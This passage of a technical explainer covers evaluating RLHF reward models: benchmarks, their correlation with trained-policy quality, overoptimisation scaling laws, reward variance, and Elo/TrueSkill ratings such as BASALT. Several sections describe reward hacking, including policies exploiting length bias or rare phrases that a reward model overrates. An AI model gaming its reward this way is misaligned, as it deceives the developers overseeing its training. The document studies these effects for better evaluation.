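| Ties | 102 | Name a colour of the rainbow | The team wrote and checked the answers |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one item on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one item in Focus. The precise instructions domain has only 160 items, so a score in it has a standard error of nearly four points.

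Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two, which lowers the score from random guessing from 50% to 25%. INF-ORM, for example, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. If it won each comparison 95.1% of the time and had to win three independent comparisons per item, it would score 0.951³, or 86%. The three comparisons aren't independent, because they share a right answer, so the format probably has a smaller effect than this. At least half of INF-ORM's drop therefore seems to come from harder items.

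### Whether the score predicts usefulness

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models pick from 16 answers to each question in seven other evaluations. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

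The benchmark predicted training results much less well. The team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these results came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, such as one that scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

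Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking answers, but it brought the policy's score only to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having started from different language models. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model. A developer who used the top model from the leaderboard as is could get almost no improvement.

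### Separating style from substance

Many test sets take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write nearly all of RM-Bench's answers, both right and wrong, and used an uncensored model for the harmful ones. Each of the 1,327 items has three right answers and three wrong ones. Each set of three contains a short answer, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting.

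Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. They fall into three groups of three:

- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score about 50%. On Hard maths items it scored only 28.4%, so it usually rated an elaborate wrong solution above a plain correct one.

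The average of the three figures can hide a model's bias towards elaborate or plain answers. In Liu and colleagues' results, one model scored 90.7% on Easy and 34.5% on Hard, while another scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. Their averages across all three figures were almost the same, at 64.9% and 64.8%, but the first model strongly favours elaborate answers and the second favours plain ones.

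Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with the reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and the p-value was 0.07, so this is weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy performance better.

### A test for legal work

A high score on general requests may not carry over to a specialist field. *LegalRewardBench* covers 41 kinds of task, mainly in Chinese law, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Around 30 language models wrote the answers. For predictions of prison sentences, a rule subtracted one point from 100 for each month of error. For most other tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored answers against a rubric written by people with legal training. The team then paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a law student agreed with the scores about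 which answer was better.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table with 84.1%, but scored only 70.9% on the legal items. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, scored 86.9%, and 91.8% when given a reference answer. Fine-tuning a smaller model on 39,000 legal comparisons produced limited and inconsistent gains.

The team also had ten reward models choose the best of four answers to other legal questions. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The answers chosen by the model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, 67.0%, scored 50.9, slightly below the 51.0 the language model scored without any selection. So an accuracy well above chance did not guarantee any benefit. The questions came from two existing legal benchmarks, 50 from each. One of these, LawBench, had also supplied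 182 of the 1,331 test items, but the order was similar on the other, which makes the overlap less worrying.

### How much room is left

The highest published scores on these four sets are at least those listed below. The RewardBench 2 figures are from 2025, and the RM-Bench figure is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores.

| Test set | Score reached | Where there is room |
|---|---|---|
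| RewardBench | Over 96% | Very little; one model has 99.2% on Chat |
| RewardBench 2 (RewardEval) | 84.1% | Precise instructions, where the leader has 66.3%; it has 98.4% on Focus |
| RM-Bench | Over 92% | Little for the strongest models, though many others do poorly on Hard |
| LegalRewardBench | 86.9% | Understanding long documents and drafting |

The figures for RewardBench and RM-Bench come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 report (2025) and are for models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on both sets are near the maximum, as are scores on parts of RewardBench 2. In Peng and colleagues' table, which doesn't include those models, WildReward-8B has the best RM-Bench average, at 77.2%, and scores 69.7% on Hard. They trained it on people's follow-up messages to a chatbot instead of on comparisons.

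*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims the best overall performance on RewardBench and RM-Bench for a model that scores 86.1% and 76.1% respectively. But its comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models and INF-ORM, which scores 95.1% on RewardBench and averages 75.4% on RM-Bench in Peng and colleagues' table. Small differences between scores from different papers mean little anyway. For example, InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 50.7% on the Hard comparisons in Liu and colleagues' results and 62.8% in Peng and colleagues'. Anyone who wants to rank two models should run both under the same conditions.

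### How a test set goes wrong

A reward model may have been trained on questions from the test set. RM-Bench took its chat requests from AlpacaEval and its maths problems from MATH, both of which developers already use to evaluate language models. When a test shares questions with an evaluation, that overlap may explain why scores on the test predict performance on the evaluation. About 70% of the requests in RewardBench 2 are unpublished messages from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap with twenty common evaluations. This protection weakens once the benchmark is public, since its items can enter training data and developers can choose whichever version of a model scores best on it.

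There are signs that this happened to RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. The difference may instead be due to the team deliberately training some of its own models on reversed preferences, since including very bad models raises the correlation between any two sensible tests.

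Length can also reveal which answer was chosen. In *LegalRewardBench*, the chosen answers are on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long on tasks that call for a decision. Longer legal answers may well be better, but a judge that simply picked the longer one would probably beat chance. A tester can check this by scoring a program that always does so. Chen and colleagues argue that a judge trained only to reach the right verdict learns such shortcuts and then produces plausible justifications for them. They therefore trained their judge to list the differences between two answers and mark which ones matter before choosing.

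When a model labels the test items, its errors become part of the test. For the Factuality items in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o labelled answers as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore agreed with the label on every remaining item, but when the team later tested it as a judge, it chose the answer labelled accurate only 73.3% of the time. Its choice apparently depended on how the team asked the question. Checking one model's labels against another's also can't reveal errors that both models make.

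A human check of an automatic scorer helps only if it is independent. The documents in *LegalRewardBench*'s drafting tasks were so long that the students judging them were shown the automatic scorer's reasons. The students agreed with the scorer's preference on 90% of those pairs, compared with 74% for tasks that tested understanding. The reasons may have swayed them, or the better draft may have been easier to recognise.

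### Choosing only items with a checkable answer

Most of these test sets leave out requests that have no right answer. Liu and colleagues removed 286 of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, such as "How are you feeling today?", because they didn't concern factual knowledge. Malik and colleagues left subjective matters and underspecified requests out of their Safety items. *LegalRewardBench* favoured tasks with clear criteria and then dropped every pair on which the student and the automatic scorer disagreed.

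Malik and colleagues used checkable answers partly because they didn't want to make one group's tastes the target for every developer. A checkable answer is also correct whoever judges it, so no survey is needed to show that a reward model is wrong when it prefers an incorrect proof to a correct one. The highest achievable score is close to 100%, so a failure is usually due to the model.

But selecting items this way changes what the test measures. Suppose a tester keeps only the 90/10 items from the population above. A model that favours the popular answer on every item scores 90%, and so does a model that favours the popular answer on the 90/10 items but the less popular one on the 60/40 items. On the full population, the first would score 75% and the second 65%. Their scores are the same on the cleaner test because it leaves out every item on which they differ.

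The missing items are common in practice, and MultiPref's annotators disagreed most about length and detail. RM-Bench treats length and formatting only as distractions from the truth. That is right when one answer is false, but when both are true, length and formatting are a large part of what people care about. Each RM-Bench item contains three correct answers in different styles, but the benchmark never compares them with one another because no one style is correct.

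A model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. INF-ORM scores 95.1% on RewardBench but 64.2% on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, another benchmark. Some of that gap must come from voters disagreeing with one another. Measuring how much comes from the model having learned the wrong preferences would require several votes on each pair.

The Ties items in RewardBench 2 partly account for requests that have several good answers. When the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, a model has to rate every correct colour above every wrong one, and it gets a higher score if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it rates red 5.0, green 4.2 and brown 3.9, the order is right, but the gap between green and brown is 0.3 and the spread between red and green is 0.8. Training a policy on these ratings would therefore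 reward choosing red over green more than choosing green over brown. The items still assume that all correct answers are equally good, which is more reasonable for colours than for advice. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because they don't fit a test in which a judge picks one best answer.

A better design keeps the checkable items to test for errors and adds a separate set of contested items, with several people's individual choices recorded for each. Log loss is the right score for the contested set because, on an item where people split 60/40, it gives a better score to a model that predicts 60% than to one that predicts 99%. Even perfect predictions of those shares wouldn't identify which answer a particular user wants, so testing for that requires a personalised test set.

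## Checking that a good score survives optimisation

A fixed test set shows how a reward model scores answers already collected. Developers then use the reward model to choose among new answers, or to train a policy that writes them. Both uses favour the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore also selects more strongly for the reward model's mistakes. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

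Suppose a request has four possible answers with true values of 10, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model swaps the scores of the top two answers, and another swaps the scores of the bottom two. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%. But the top-scored answer has a true value of 2 with the first model and 10 with the second.

The harm also depends on how many answers the reward model chooses from. The table gives the average result over every set of one, two, three or four answers.

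| Answers to choose from | Learned score of the pick, either model | True value, top two swapped | True value, bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 4.50 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

With the first model, choosing between two answers is better than picking at random, but choosing among four is worse. The learned score rises identically for both models, so a developer who watched only that score couldn't tell them apart.

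### Rare mistakes

A reward model's mistake can be too rare to affect its accuracy much and still determine which answer it picks. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model give it the highest possible score. Only about one test pair in 500 includes such an answer, so accuracy hardly changes. When the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, it picks one with the phrase 1.6% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and 98% with 4,000. Training a policy has a similar effect, because each rewarded attempt that contains the phrase makes the phrase more likely in later attempts.

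Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently small average error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. This can happen because the average weights each mistake by how common it is in the data, and optimisation can make a rare mistake common. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, as developers usually do, doesn't always remove the problem.

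### Raising the pressure in steps

A tester can look for overoptimisation directly:

1. Choose a starting policy and a set of requests that the reward model hasn't trained on.
2. Apply the reward model with increasing pressure. Either let it pick the best of n answers for larger and larger n, or train a policy on its scores and save a copy at regular intervals.
3. At each step, record the average learned score and an independent measure of quality.
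4. Plot both against the amount of pressure, and note where the independent measure stops rising.

Best-of-n takes much less computation because one batch of answers gives the whole curve. If the tester sorts N answers from the lowest learned score to the highest, the answer in place i has the highest score in a random set of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To get the average true value at each n, the tester multiplies each answer's true value by its probability and adds the results. The table above uses this calculation with N = 4.

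An independent test is harder to arrange. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually judge the trained policy by human approval, which the reward model also learned from, so the test tends to fail in the same places as the training. It adds that the result depends on the training algorithm, network and computing budget, and that nobody knows which of these matter most. A program that checks answers to maths problems is more independent than a second group of hurried annotators, though it covers fewer requests.

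Researchers usually measure pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For each answer the new policy gives, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes it, and then average over answers. Best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence from the starting policy is 1.84 nats for the best of 16 samples, 5.91 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n moves away from the starting policy slowly as n grows.

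### The gold-model experiment

Drawing a smooth curve this way takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and optimised policies against them. They could then score any number of the policies' answers with the gold model to see how much of the improvement in the smaller models' scores also appeared in the gold model's scores.

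They fitted a curve to the gold score for each method of optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

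For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Picking the best of about 147 answers reaches this peak and raises the gold score by 1.00. The best of 16 already gains 0.90, while the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, about a third less than the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as much data improved it substantially.

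The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and the two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold score against learned score. Adding a KL penalty to the training raised the learned score for a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had a similar effect to stopping early. The team notes that this finding may depend on their training settings.

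Random error in the reward model doesn't explain why the gold score falls. If the learned score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the highest-scored answers are still better than average. With equal variance in the noise and the true values, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average. More selection then always improves true quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

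Developers can counter this by collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

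The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model represents whatever the annotators chose, so the experiment can't detect a policy that gets better at winning approval without becoming more useful. The gold and learned models also share an architecture and may share some mistakes, in which case the measured curves understate the problem.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

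*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested whether measurements of a reward model that take little compute can predict what people think of the policy it trains. This work produced a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The first part contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 language models and more than 121 languages. Seven metrics compare a reward model with these votes. One is pairwise accuracy, excluding ties. Three measure whether the reward model ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the human votes do, or gives them the same win rates against each other. The other three measure whether its confidence in that ranking is appropriate.

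The second part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, in general knowledge, maths, science, programming and following instructions. A program or answer key determines which answers are correct. The Berkeley team removed most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. Five metrics apply here:

- pairwise accuracy on one right and one wrong answer
- ROC AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones
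- the best average result the reward model reaches as it chooses from 1 to 32 answers
- its result with all 32
- its average squared shortfall from a perfect chooser.

The last three are a small overoptimisation test. On the programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of answers grew.

To find out which of the 12 metrics matter, the team used nine reward models to train the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one picked at random by rank became the rejected one. The team then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies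 and three unmodified models.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on human votes | People's rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
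| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, therefore produced no detectable improvement. The best one raised the rating by 38 points, which on the Elo scale means the trained policy would beat the starting policy about 55% of the time.

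Accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of these ratings. The two metrics based on the rank order of the 20 language models barely predicted them. Among the subjects with checkable answers, maths was the most useful. The team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and people's ratings. This rose to 0.80 when the team scored each reward model's accuracy by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence of this kind in favour of leaderboards designed to find a model's shortcomings instead of averaging over them.

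RewardBench did badly by comparison. Among these nine reward models, those that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to get lower ratings from people. However, the team had picked the models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a test that separates good models from bad ones can still fail to rank the best ones correctly.

There were also only nine policies, so a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the rise to 0.80 could easily be chance. Favouring longer answers also raises the accuracy scores. A program that always prefers the longer answer scored 59.8% on the human votes, higher than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, had the second-best average of the nine on checkable answers, and the policy trained with it was the fourth best. Finally, the policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of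 answers, and the team notes that methods such as PPO, which keep producing new answers, may be more prone to overoptimisation.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got more cases by giving up human judges. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with different shares of the labels reversed. Each took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairings. They measured the outcome by the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

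(policy trained on the copy − starting policy) / (policy trained on the gold model − starting policy)

All three terms are gold scores. The share is one minus normalised regret, with the starting policy as the baseline instead of random behaviour.

Higher accuracy on RewardBench's prompts generally went with better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts how well a reward model picks answers better than how well it works in training. But reward models with about the same accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. Optimisation caused almost no decline in gold score with one gold model, while with another the score declined for nearly every copy.

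Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the only fault were independent, normally distributed noise. Their equations simplify to:

true gain / learned gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

With a reward model that is 60% accurate, about 10% of the gain in its own score would be real improvement. The share would be half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Some measured results were far from these predictions. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to losses from random error, but it doesn't show how the reward model behaves on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

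The choice of test pairs makes some difference. For PPO, accuracy was more informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and for best-of-n when it compared middling answers with poor ones. This fits the example of the four answers, where a mistake among the best answers matters more as optimisation pressure increases. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, the extra answers helped only with best-of-n.

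Calibration error, which matters for predicting people's choices, was almost unrelated to policy quality (0.17 and 0.06). This makes sense for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores determines which answer is chosen.

These ten reward models all had the same architecture and differed only in random label errors, so they may behave more uniformly than reward models from different developers. But more realistic comparisons support the main finding. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy twice, each time with a different language model as the judge. The two judges had similar scores on three reward-model benchmarks, and the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. But on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

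*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a likely cause for one such difference. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answers at a stable length. The larger reward model also led to better results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, but a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably lead to better results.

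### Why training can be slow with an accurate reward model

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers too similarly, even if it ranks them correctly. Suppose one gives the four answers from the start of this section scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. Its ranking is perfect, but the differences are so small that training on them would barely push a policy towards the better answers.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers. It proves that the time policy-gradient training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the scores are ten times closer together, the variance is a hundred times smaller, and the minimum time is about 4.6 times longer. Comparing reward models by their variance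 is meaningful only if the tester first puts them all on the same overall scale.

They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers very similar scores. Training the policy with the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training it with less accurate models. In the first two passes through the data, training with one imperfect model raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, because that model spread the scores further apart.

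After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in true reward, compared with −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for an average of the two. The negative figure comes from only seven rewards, one of which the team designed to be accurate but slow to learn from, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance affects how fast a policy learns, but in longer runs the policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, so accuracy affects how long a policy can safely be trained.

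The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward. A single leaderboard therefore can't identify the best reward model for every policy. Best-of-n is simpler, because a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer, however close the scores are.

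Their results also bear on which answers to test with. The reward model trained only on the existing dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy pairs. A developer who tested on the dataset would have chosen the first model, although high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's answers tended to lead to overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's answers, but their reward models had all trained on the same answers, so such a test could reveal less.

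One way to improve the accuracy measure is to give more weight to the mistakes that harm training most. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this on three families of language models. Weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with performance was still sometimes weak.

### The gold-model experiment in 2026

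Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how far to optimise with a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, learned models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution and gives an upper limit:

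gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. If pM is 100, the logarithm is 5.3. The gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations, and optimising beyond 5.3 nats, roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 545 answers, can't raise that limit. With a hundred times as much data, pM is 10,000 and the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, only 37% higher.

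Aouad and colleagues report that a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, with both best-of-n and another optimisation method. A developer can't easily measure p, so the formula is more useful for deciding how to change the amount of optimisation as the data grow than for choosing the initial amount.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests reward models that are language models and write a verdict on which of two stories is better. Some reasoned before answering and others gave only the verdict. The gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes, agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only models did at every size. But policies trained with the verdict-only models reached the higher peak gold score in seven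 of eight matched comparisons.

In one comparison, with judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy whose judge was the same language model with no training in judging had reached 542. On the fixed test, the trained reasoning judge had been right 83% of the time and the untrained one 60%. The trained reasoning judge therefore looks better than the untrained one when their policies are compared at their peaks, but worse when they are compared at the last step.

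These results may not show that reasoning is the cause. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may have given higher scores to policies trained with similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. The gap between accuracy on a fixed test and results in training has now appeared with several kinds of reward model, but its cause may differ from case to case.

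### What to report when full training costs too much

Few developers can train a policy with every reward model they consider and have people judge the results. A best-of-n test on the policy they intend to train takes much less work. With 500 requests and 64 answers to each, the reward model scores 32,000 answers without human work. People then compare the reward model's top-scoring answer at n = 4, 16 and 64 with a random answer to the same request. That takes 1,500 comparisons, and each of the three win rates has a standard error of about two percentage points.

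A useful report would include:

- the learned score and the human win rate at each n, including any n at which the win rate fell
- accuracy on the policy's own answers, with a separate figure for pairs of good answers
- accuracy in the weakest category as well as on average
- reward variance for this policy, after putting the reward models on a common scale
- the number of comparisons the reward model trained on, and the policy and method of optimisation that the results apply to.

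A rising curve up to n = 64 covers a divergence of only 3.2 nats, and a long training run can go much further. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when compared by learned score than by divergence, so the report should also give the highest average learned score in the best-of-n test. Once a training run passes that score, the test provides no evidence about it, and the developer needs new human judgments of the policy's answers. The match is rough even below that score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in learned score than best-of-n for the same true improvement.

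If the budget allows one training run per reward model, a smaller policy can give an early indication of when quality starts to fall, since quality peaked at nearly the same divergence for both policy sizes in the gold-model experiment. A smaller policy is less reliable for choosing between reward models, because the reward model that works best for it may not work best for the large policy.

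## Rating systems by having people compare their work

The best-of-n test has people compare answers from one system. People can also compare the work of two systems, and the tester can then rate the systems in almost the same way as chess players. Both systems do the same task, a person picks the better result, and the tester calculates ratings from many such choices with the Elo or Bradley–Terry formula. This tests the finished system, so it works whether or not the system has a reward model.

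As with the Swedish chess programs, not every pair of systems has to be compared directly. Fitting the ratings means finding values that make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

### How many comparisons a rating needs

A 53% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.53/0.47), or about 21 Elo points. For two evenly matched systems, the 95% confidence interval around a measured win rate is ±1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so an interval of ±3 percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons. With that many comparisons, a measured win rate of 53% has an interval from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a lead of 0 to 42 Elo points.

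That is barely enough to say which system is better. If the true win rate is 53%, about half of all tests of this size will give an interval that includes 50%. With 2,200 comparisons, about one in five will.

In Elo points, the interval is roughly plus or minus 681/√n for n comparisons. An interval of plus or minus 10 points takes about 4,600 comparisons, and plus or minus 5 takes four times as many. Draws increase the number needed. If judges call 40% of comparisons a draw, the tester needs about 1,800 to get 1,070 decisive ones. The formula also requires the comparisons to be independent, so a thousand judgments of the same ten requests are weak evidence of how the systems would do on others.

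### BASALT, a competition without a reward function

The Minecraft competition BASALT applied this method to tasks whose success no program could check. Shah, Wild and colleagues designed four of them:

- find a cave, without digging down to reach one
- build a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it
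- build a new house in the style of the village, without damaging the village.

Teams received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, and could train their agents by almost any method. The organisers then ran every agent in the same test worlds. Judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents starting from the same point, and chose the agent that did better.

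The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft researchers devised for online games. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β is how much a player's performance varies from one game to the next. Less certain ratings move further after each result. Under the usual settings, a newcomer starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.3. If it beats an established player with the same μ and a σ of 0.7, its rating rises by about 5.4 points, while the loser's falls by 0.04. The organisers could also use the uncertainties to choose the next pair of videos, so that judges spent their time on the most informative comparisons.

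### Results in 2021 and 2022

The first BASALT competition needed thousands of comparisons. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three teams and 0.05 for the fourth. They thought a second round of judging might well change the order of the top three. Each agent's rating on a task had an uncertainty of about 0.7. If errors on different tasks are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has a standard error of a little under 0.5, so even the gap between third and fourth place is only about one standard error.

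KAIROS won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. It averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, so another team would have won without the waterfall task. All the teams scored about the same on the house task. The best agents at finding caves clearly beat the organisers' baseline, which imitated the recordings, but succeeded far less often than people do.

In 2022 the organisers added two human players from their own team and an agent that acted at random. The table gives some of the scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The top row is the average of the two people's scores.

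| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

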